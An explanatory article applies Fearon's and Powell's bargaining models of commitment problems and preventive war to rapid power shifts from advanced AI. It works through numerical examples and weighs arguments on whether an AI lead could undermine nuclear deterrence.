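# Commitment problems under rapid power shifts from advanced AI

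## Why can an expected power shift wreck a deal both sides want?

In the theory of bargaining between states, a commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so. In the classic case, one state expects to become much stronger while its rival expects to lose ground, and the growing state cannot bind itself to generous terms that it will soon be able to refuse. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how rational governments could end up at war. Writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it, mostly with the United States and China in mind, because a state with a long lead in AI might gain power relative to its rivals very quickly.

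Much of the theory goes back to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which begins with the puzzle of why governments fight when they know beforehand that war will kill people and destroy property. Whatever settlement the fighting produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it at the start.

Several familiar answers don't address the question. The absence of a world government, which political scientists call anarchy, explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would pass over a bargain that spares them the losses of war. Each side's expectation of gaining from a fight isn't enough either, since a bargain might give each of them more. Fearon made the same complaint about the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still can. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it ought to be willing to make concessions,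 now and later, to avoid one. The usual account doesn't explain what prevents those concessions.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's illustration, two parties can agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so on average it is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Neither will accept less than that in a deal, but any split that gives both more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, leaves both better off than fighting.

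In general, let the stake be worth 1, let p be the chance that a given state would win a war, and let a and b be the losses that fighting would impose on that state and its opponent. War is worth p − a to the state and 1 − p − b to the opponent. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever the state's share lies between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A lopsided balance of power moves the range without closing it, so a state with a 10 percent chance of victory should still get a settlement, though a poor one.

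Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy all-or-nothing gambles. And the parties must be able to divide the stake finely enough for a split to fall within the range.

### Two explanations and a disputed third

One reason bargaining can fail is an information problem. States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to exaggerate or conceal it to get better terms. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began at once. Those probabilities add up to far more than 1, and much of the excess came from things that Japanese leaders knew and Russian leaders did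 not, such as how well the reformed Japanese army could fight. Japan could hardly correct this by announcing its strength, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast about the army, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

A commitment problem, by contrast, can remain even when nobody is hiding anything. Both sides may agree on who would win, fully understand each other's aims, and see the same range of deals, yet have no assurance that a deal made now will hold later.

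Fearon also considered a third explanation, that some goods cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. He accepted the logic but doubted that it mattered much in practice, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns, or draw lots (mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts). When states refuse such arrangements, he thought, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the good itself.

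Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation. War over a throne is like a lottery that destroys part of what the two sides have. If one side would win with probability 0.6, the two could hold a peaceful lottery with the same odds and avoid the destruction, leaving both better off in expectation. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and may prefer to use it. Powell compared this to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't then go to court anyway. On this view, there are two explanations for war between rational states, and disputes over indivisible goods are a kind of commitment problem. The logic seems right, but it leaves open how often leaders could persuade their own public to accept a lottery over a throne or a holy site.

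Better intelligence and franker diplomacy can help with an information problem, but they may do nothing for a commitment problem and can even make war more likely. Powell interpreted Britain's path to war in 1939 this way. As British leaders grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, they also became surer that they would rather fight than let him have it.

### How a shift in power removes every workable offer

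The model has to run over time to show how a power shift produces a commitment problem. The version below simplifies Fearon's and gives the probabilities from the point of view of the declining state, whose relative power is about to fall. Its opponent, the rising state, is about to gain relative power.

In every period, the two states divide a stake worth 1. A payoff in the next period is worth d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1; a d close to 1 means the states are patient. The winner of a war takes the whole stake in that period and every later one, which is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). War reduces the declining state's payoff by c, once. The declining state would win a war in the current period with probability p, but from the next period onward with only a lower probability q. Both states know all of this.

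Fighting now is therefore worth p/(1 − d) − c to the declining state.

If the two states keep the peace, the rising state sets the terms in the next period, after power has shifted. It will offer the declining state only what that state could expect from a war at the new odds, q/(1 − d) − c. If that value is negative, the offer can be zero, because the declining state would still prefer accepting nothing to fighting.

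The rising state is still vulnerable today and wants to buy its rival off. The most it can hand over now is the entire stake, worth 1. It can promise more for later, but both sides can work out that it will then concede only what the rival could get by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 plus d times the rival's war value next period, or just 1 if that value is negative. If fighting now is worth more than this to the rival, no offer will prevent war.

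Take d = 0.9 and c = 1, and let the declining state's chance of winning drop from 0.5 to 0.2.

| What the declining state compares | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5/(1 − 0.9) − 1 | 4 |
| War next period, after the shift | 0.2/(1 − 0.9) − 1 | 1 |
| Best credible peace | 1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.9 |

The declining state attacks because war is worth 4 to it, while the best possible peace, in which its rival offers it everything on the table today, is worth 1.9. Fearon wrote the same condition in terms of the rising state's chance of winning a war, which here goes from 0.5 to 0.8. War follows when d times the later chance, minus the present chance, exceeds c(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor and c is the declining state's cost of war. With d = 0.9 and c = 1, the first quantity is 0.22 and the second is 0.01.

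If war would also cost the rising state 1, war is worth 4 to each side. An even split of the stake in every period, forever, would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer the split to war. But after the shift, war would be worth 7 to the rising state, so unless someone enforces the agreement, it will demand more than 5 and the declining state will give way. To make peace worthwhile for the declining state today, the rising state would have to leave it about a third of the stake in every later period, but it will leave only a tenth.

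The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself now to fight next period over any offer below a third, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to attack today. But the threat isn't believable, because when the time comes, fighting and accepting a tenth will both be worth 1 to it.

### Fear of the peace

In this model, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, as Fearon put it. Neither state expects an attack after the shift, because the rising state can then get what it wants by asking. In the usual picture of preventive war, by contrast, a state strikes first to avoid an invasion later. The declining state in this model is harder to reassure, because it would lose nearly everything it cared about through a series of peaceful concessions even if its rival sincerely promised never to start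 a war and kept that promise.

He interpreted the 1991 Gulf War this way. If Iraq had held Kuwait and then Saudi Arabia, it would have had great power over the price and supply of oil, though it was never going to invade the United States. A war over Kuwait could prevent Iraq from gaining that power, whatever Saddam Hussein's later intentions might have been.

The First World War is a more instructive case because it fits this explanation only partly. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army grow and expected a bolder Russian policy in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary, their main ally. In principle, Russia could have promised to hold back there in return for being left alone. Fearon thought such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would be drawn into a somewhat more aggressive policy and Austria would have to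 accept it. But he did not conclude that this problem caused the war. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fear of Russian growth made them more willing to take a risk, and the risk came from their uncertainty about what Russia and Britain would do.

Scholars disagree about how common the pattern is. A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argued that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. A reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues more broadly that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient account has to leave the outbreak of a particular war partly to chance. Fearon had conceded part of this, noting that anarchy and private information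 are always present, so neither alone can explain why one dispute ends in war and the next does not. The model is useful mostly because it includes quantities that vary from case to case, such as the size of the shift and the losses from fighting. It identifies situations in which no credible offer is good enough, but it does not estimate how often states face them. It also treats each state as a single rational actor, which is not quite true of any government.

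Fearon noticed that if sources of power can be transferred between states, the rising state may want to give some up to make the shift smaller and possibly avoid an attack. He saw this in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

### One mechanism behind three problems

In the worked example the rising state dictates terms in every period, but Powell gave a more general condition that does not depend on who makes the offers. It applies wherever the parties divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use force to lock in an expected share, though doing so destroys part of the total. He had found the same structure in studies of coups, civil wars and American bureaucratic politics.

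Write T for the value of the whole stream, D for what the declining state could secure by fighting now, R for what the rising state could secure by fighting now, and R′ for what the rising state could secure by fighting next period. Bargaining must break down when

d × R′ − R > T − (R + D).

The left side measures how far power shifts towards the rising state within one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could take by force. A deal fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

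This condition allows for peace more easily than the earlier calculation did. It assumes only that the rising state will never settle for less than it could win by fighting, so the whole surplus from avoiding a later war could in principle go to the declining state. In the example, T is 10 and, if war costs each side 1, R and D are both 4 while R′ is 7. The left side is then 2.3 and the right side is 2. The best credible offer rises from 1.9 to 3.7, which is still less than the 4 the declining state could get by fighting. The margin is thin. If war cost each side 1.2 instead of 1, a credible deal would depend on how the two states split the surplus. It would be possible on these terms, but if the rising state kept the whole surplus, its rival would still be better off fighting.

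Powell argued more broadly that a single mechanism lies behind three problems that Fearon had treated separately. Preventive war, the case described above, is the most obvious. Another is the advantage of striking first. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Their underlying strength isn't changing, but Powell argued that holding fire itself shifts power, because it gives the other gunslinger the chance to shoot first.

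In the remaining case, the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights or the parts of Czechoslovakia that Hitler demanded at Munich. Giving it up today weakens a state in the next round of bargaining, so the state may refuse a concession it could easily accept if it were sure to be the last. Fearon later showed that, in theory, the states never fight if power shifts smoothly with each slice of territory. Instead, one keeps asking for a little more and the other keeps giving it. War requires a sudden jump in power, such as when the loss of a mountain pass sharply changes a state's odds of winning.

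These cases have similar conditions for war. Suppose war destroys a fraction k of the stake and both states are very patient. Under Powell's condition, preventive war then requires the rising state's chance of victory to climb by more than k/(1 − k). For first strikes, a state's chance of victory when it attacks must exceed its chance when its rival attacks by more than the same amount. In one version of the territorial case, the sudden jump must be at least that large. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the threshold is 25 percentage points in all three cases.

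Powell did not think that all commitment problems depend on a shift in power. Even when power is stable, a state may fight because deterring its rival year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat once. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war".

### Prevention and preemption

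Preventive war and first strikes share a mechanism, but they are different things that everyday usage often blurs. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy traced the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state is losing ground to a rising adversary, and to their fear of what will follow. In a later commentary, Levy explained that preemption responds to an attack that leaders believe is imminent, and aims to gain the advantage of moving first. Leaders considering preemption think in days or hours, while those considering preventive war may be looking years ahead, at a rival that has no plan to attack anyone.

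From here on, "preventive action" means force, sabotage or economic denial used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The AI debate also confuses preventive with pre-emptive action. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay by OscarD (2025), applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment, but describes the resulting danger as "pre-emptive war". A strike meant to keep a rival from finishing such a system would be preventive, unless the rival were about to attack.

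### Who is rising when the leader pulls ahead

Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work and could change the balance of power between states. The first part of this definition follows common usage. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly takes artificial general intelligence to be a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a broad range and with some autonomy. The definition includes power because commitment problems come from changes in what states could win by force or pressure, so even very capable AI would not create one unless it changed those prospects. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, states without qualification that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. This is a forecast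 by a company that builds the technology, and others dispute how far the change would go.

The most extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one state secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. A commitment problem can arise from a much smaller shift in power. In the example, the deal collapses even though the declining state would still have a one-in-five chance of winning a war after the shift. A decisive strategic advantage would reduce that chance to nearly zero and keep it there.

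In the model, a "rising" state is one whose relative power is about to grow, even if it is already the stronger state. People usually use the word for a challenger catching up with an established power. Suppose the leader would win a war today with probability 0.6 and next period with probability 0.9, so its weaker rival's chances fall from 0.4 to 0.1. With the same patience and cost of war, fighting now is worth 3 to the rival and the best peace is worth 1, so the rival prefers to fight now even though it would probably lose.

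*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the AI case this way, with the United States as the country whose power might jump and its adversaries as the countries that might take extreme preventive action. If America's lead in AI turns into power, the United States is the rising state and China the declining one. A Chinese breakthrough that left American developers behind would reverse these roles. The basic model takes the power shift as given, but this one would come from investments that a government could in principle forgo or bargain over. Patell and Guest allow that such a dramatic shift may not be technically possible, but they think the risk of preventive action could rise anyway if America's adversaries saw its AI development as a severe enough threat.

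## Could advanced AI shift power that far?

Writers who expect advanced AI to upset the balance of power often treat three claims as one: that a lead in AI would make one state much stronger than its rivals, that the lead would last, and that it would protect the state from nuclear retaliation. Each could be true without the others. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, gave two examples in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they can rarely force it to give way on anything it cares about. And for a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but this advantage was brief and never large enough to let the United States disarm the Soviet Union.

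Definitions of decisive strategic advantage combine these claims in different ways. The one given earlier requires the advantage to last indefinitely. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* instead defines it as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return, an ability that might last only a few weeks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state get its way while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the United States would be nearly certain to prevail over China but might still put some of its own cities at risk.

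### How a lead in AI could become power over rivals

A small lead in AI could grow if AI took over the work of improving AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. They don't assume that progress would speed up nearly that much, but they point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

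Suppose the leader began this process six months before its rival. By the time the rival began, the leader would have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability would be ten times larger than a six-month lead would have produced before. For this to happen, AI would have to run research without waiting for people, and the leader would need enough compute for both the AI researchers and their experiments. AI would also have to get better at making discoveries at least as fast as they became harder to make. Finally, the leader would have to stop its rival from copying the results.

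New weapons are a more direct route to power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which a state might get from next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. In either case, the state has to build the weapons and learn to use them. Fearon gives the example of drone swarms in his 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. AI might work out how to make the swarms extremely effective, but the state would still need factories, and its armed forces would have to make thousands of further decisions before using the swarms in combat.

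Cyber operations need less new hardware, so they might give an advantage sooner. Fearon thinks one side could fight a conventional war much more effectively, at least for a while, if it could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the other side's communications and targeting. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, neither could be confident that its own systems would work when needed, so both might be more cautious about starting a complex operation.

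The last route is economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of a skilled labour force, so a country's output would depend on how many advanced chips it had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Growth on this scale would have to overcome shortages of physical resources and delays in procurement and production. The state would then have to turn its wealth into military strength. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which he regards as mostly a political and organisational problem.

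### The case for a decisive advantage

The case for a decisive advantage doesn't depend on predicting any particular weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every later military invention. They compare a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he predicted that older militaries would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years and that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

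The lead could also become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a point beyond which the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Delaney suggests that the leader could reach this point by using its AI to interfere with rivals' AI development while it built up an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage.

To defeat nuclear deterrence, a state would have to remove its rival's secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that reveal submarines by making the ocean "transparent", AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that stops the remaining missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons could knock out command centres and nuclear weapons especially quickly. Pimpale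 (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts that for decades no nuclear power has been able to disarm its rivals without provoking devastating retaliation, but thinks a large AI lead could change that.

This argument depends largely on the speed of research, because nuclear forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If research into finding submarines went ten times faster, those eleven years would produce more than a century of progress at the old pace. But the tenfold figure comes from a thought experiment about AI research. Undersea sensing research also needs instruments and sea trials, which would probably speed up less.

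Some formal work assumes a shift this large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which whoever first develops aligned artificial general intelligence will dominate the other side in every domain, leaving the loser with a payoff of about zero. The model can show how states would behave under that assumption, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

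Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the bargaining model, disagrees with all this in his chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution". He uses "AGI" to mean everything from current systems to superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on AI stopping at human level.

He first objects to debates in which AI can do anything that the laws of physics allow. In such debates, people can answer every proposed defence by imagining a new power for the AI, so the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. He asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It could not predict which line of attack a general would choose by flipping a coin in private. It could not reliably predict wars and other complex events, because it would lack most of the information it needed. It also could not remove the conflicts of interest that arise whenever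 large numbers of people have to reorganise their work.

Fearon argues that the effects of nuclear weapons come not only from their destructive power but also, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, from a state's ability to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, a country in its position would have been almost helpless against a great power without another's protection, but its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He says conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

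On this view, AI would overturn the nuclear revolution only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Even with superb data analysis, it would rely on a vast amount of hardware working as intended. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. A plan with a thousand independent steps that all had to work would succeed only about 37 percent of the time, even if each step worked 99.9 percent of the time. Planners can build in spares, so this isn't an estimate for a real attack. But without a realistic test, they would struggle to know how reliable each step was, or whether one hidden fault affected many of them.

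The defender can also make the task harder. It can deploy decoys, which the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks could make the task arbitrarily difficult. It can hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not reach them.

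A cyberattack on the command system looks easier, but the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States already keep much of this equipment air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) and could do so more rigorously. For orders that have to travel by radio, Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes.

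He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can multiply the number of objects a defender has to track. Attackers worried about interference with a missile's guidance could program it offline and never contact it again, though he admits this would be dangerous. Even a flawless missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by undersea drone or a smuggling network. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

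Fearon is more persuasive about reliability than about some of the imagined threats. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear command system. He also accepts that AI could improve a first strike's odds of success against forces that stay as they are. But he argues that the threatened state would adapt, at a speed that depends on its politics and organisations, and that the resulting arms race could itself be dangerous. He doubts that somewhat better odds would lead leaders to plan a first strike in cold blood, and expects more danger from mutual fear in a crisis.

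### Would countermeasures come in time?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion but say more about the exceptions. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and the submarines can be so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at once, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

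Road-mobile launchers may be more exposed. AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to pick vehicles out of satellite images, and this could greatly shrink the area an attacker had to search and bomb. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster driving, that don't require AI as good as its rival's.

Missile defence has to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that might stop North Korea's arsenal, but not one the size of Russia's, and would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. An attack on command networks might not prevent retaliation either. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

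The two sides also disagree about how AI-enabled deception would affect deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", which would mask a state's intentions or capabilities, among the weapons that could undermine deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Geist thinks such a machine could preserve deterrence by hiding the forces an attacker needs to find. Both could be right, since deception may protect a state's weapons while making its plans harder to read.

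*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes, for comparison, a simple model of how sure a nuclear attacker would have to be of success before striking first. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and π the chance of success. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt, the strike is worth making only if πV > (1 − π)D, or π > D/(V + D). Leaders who think retaliation would be 100 times as bad as success would be good need to be more than 99 percent sure of success. If they think it would be only five times as bad, they need to be more than about 83 percent sure.

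Nuclear strategists disagree about which of these leaders is more realistic. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing twenty cities as far worse than losing two. On that view, AI could strengthen American threats even if it fell far short of making a perfect strike possible.

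The case for deterrence is weakest on timing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Rivals would notice a state filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice that it had suddenly become much better at interpreting intelligence it already collected. To exploit that advantage, though, its leaders would have to stake their country on an untested system, and militaries usually take far longer to absorb a technology than engineers take to invent it.

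Coates, in a study that Patell and Guest cited as forthcoming in February 2026, also concludes that technical conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely, even for the only state with powerful AI. Delaney weighs the possibility of a runaway lead against the difficulty of disabling every warhead, and thinks that even exotic attacks, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, could leave dozens of weapons usable. Delaney estimates a probability of about 70 percent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, but this is an estimate of Chinese leaders' beliefs, which may differ from what would happen.

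### Evidence on pace and on the size of leads

Much of the evidence on pace is expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that. Forecast dates have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AI of this kind within a decade. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller did not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s, and thought major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to integrate it. The time needed for integration may matter more for the balance of power than the date the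 technology arrives.

The evidence that AI already helps to build AI is firmer. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are "arguably" visible, because coding agents have become so important in AI engineering. They also cite PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. But Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" only for research that runs without people, not for AI-assisted work. Even if a laboratory reported that AI wrote most of its code or led a large share of its projects, that would not show that each generation of AI speeds up the next by enough to keep the acceleration going. It would be even weaker evidence about weapons.

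Delaney points out that the size of the gap matters, since reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy. The gap could stay small if progress is gradual or if the follower steals the leader's models. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans get there first and then put the technology to better use. However, China's smaller supply of compute could leave it behind even if it had the same models.

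A common way to measure the gap is to count the months until a rival's model matches the leader's best score on a test. The same method can compare closed models with open ones, which anyone can download. These lags give some idea of how quickly capabilities spread, but they don't cover systems that laboratories keep to themselves, the number of copies each country could run, or how well its armed forces would use them. If research accelerated, the difference in capability could grow even if the lag stayed at six months. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A short lag is therefore some evidence against a lasting monopoly, but it can't rule out a temporary military advantage.

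### What nuclear retaliation does to the bargaining

Under Powell's condition, a deal fails when the shift in power exceeds the surplus from peace, so much depends on whether the ability to retaliate survives. Suppose both states are very patient, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would destroy half of what they are bargaining over. Fighting is then worth a quarter of the total to each state, and peace saves the half that war would destroy.

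If the threat of retaliation survives, a later war would still destroy half of the total. Even certain victory would then give the rising state only the other half, which exceeds what it would get by fighting today by a quarter of the total. That gain is smaller than the surplus from peace, so a workable deal exists however far the odds move. If AI let the rising state win with no retaliation and no destruction, war would give it the whole total, a gain of three-quarters over fighting today. That gain is larger than the surplus, so no credible offer could satisfy both sides. The declining state could get a quarter by fighting today but might have nothing if it waited.

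The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a large AI lead is much less dangerous to a bargain if it leaves nuclear retaliation intact. This protection is weaker in a war that both sides expect to keep limited. If fighting would destroy only a tenth of what is at stake, a rise of a little over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of victory is enough to break the deal. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and mentions that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A commitment problem could arise there, provided both governments believed the war would stay limited.

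## How do speed, size and uncertainty change the incentives?

In the worked example, the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to drop from 0.5 to 0.2 in a single period. It attacks because fighting now is worth 4 to it, while the best credible peace is worth only 1.9. People who forecast the effects of AI disagree about nearly every feature of this example: how fast power would shift, how far, whether it would shift at all, and how destructive a war would be. This section changes these features one at a time and holds the other numbers fixed.

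### Spreading the shift over time

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls to 0.2, but in six steps of five percentage points. After the first step, war would be worth 3.5 to it (0.45 × 10 − 1). The rising state can therefore offer it the whole stake today, worth 1, plus a future worth 0.9 × 3.5, for a total of 4.15. Fighting now is worth only 4 to the declining state, so a deal is possible. A deal is also possible at every later step. At the last one, the offer is worth 1.9 and fighting is worth 1.5.

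To keep this peace, the rising state has to give its rival at least 85 percent of the stake in the first period, 80 percent in the second, and so on down to 60 percent in the sixth. Once power stops shifting, the rival's share falls to 10 percent, the same as after a sudden shift. The slower shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival for those gains while it still has a reason to.

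The incentives depend on how far power shifts in the time it takes to hand over one period's benefits. Holding talks six times as often wouldn't help, because there would be only about a sixth as much to share out in each round.

If each state starts with an even chance of winning a war, the rising state can avoid war by making concessions as long as its rival's chance suddenly drops by no more than about 7 percentage points. This limit assumes that the rising state will later concede only what its rival could get by fighting. The limit is about 27 points under Powell's more generous condition, in which the declining state might receive the whole surplus from avoiding a later war. Between these limits, the outcome depends on how the states expect to split that surplus.

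### Slow shifts that still end in war

Krainin (2015) derived a sufficient condition for preventive war and concluded from it that relatively slow shifts in power can cause war if they persist, and that the war may start only after some delay.

Powell's condition compares the surplus from peace with the power that shifts in one period, so it can miss the effect of a long decline. Under the generous version of the offer used earlier, with war costing each side 1, if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and stays there, the best credible offer is worth 4.6 to that state and fighting is worth 4. If its chance starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.1, the best offer is worth 2.8 and fighting is worth 2. Either fall alone leaves room for a deal, but if the second follows the first, no deal is possible at the start. The rising state can give up the entire stake for two periods, which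 is worth 1.9 today. After that, it will insist on at least 8 of the remaining 10, because it could win that much by force. The 2 left for its rival is worth 1.62 today, so the whole offer is worth 3.52, less than the 4 from fighting at the start.

The rising state has nothing more to offer, because it can never hand over more than the whole stake in any one period, however much it stands to gain later. Patience makes the problem worse, because a few good years at the start do little to compensate a state that cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Between very patient states, the total size of the shift matters more than its pace.

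The delay is easier to see with a different path. Suppose the declining state loses 5 percentage points in each of two periods and then 30 at once, which takes it to 0.1. Both states foresee the collapse from the start. The declining state still waits in the second period, because war is then worth 3.5 to it, while accepting a generous deal and fighting one period later could be worth as much as 3.7. It attacks in the third period, just before the collapse, when fighting is worth 3 and the best peace is worth 2.8. If AI shifted power gradually for some years and then suddenly, a calm response to the gradual shift would be weak evidence of how states would respond to the jump.

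Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, found similar waiting in a model where one state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme and another observes its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Because progress and discovery both depend partly on chance, the weapon sometimes surprises the observer, who may also start a "mistaken" preventive war. Their evidence from actual nuclear programmes fits the model, since a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain how most confrontations over these programmes went.

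### A shift that may not come

Suppose the sudden drop in the declining state's chance of winning, from 0.5 to 0.2, might not happen, in which case the odds stay even. War next period is then worth 1 to the state if the drop happens and 4 if it doesn't. If the drop has a 20 percent chance of happening, the best credible peace is worth 4.06 and the state can accept it. At 30 percent, that peace is worth 3.79 and the state fights. The tipping point is about 22 percent, or about 17 percent if the drop would leave the state with no chance of winning.

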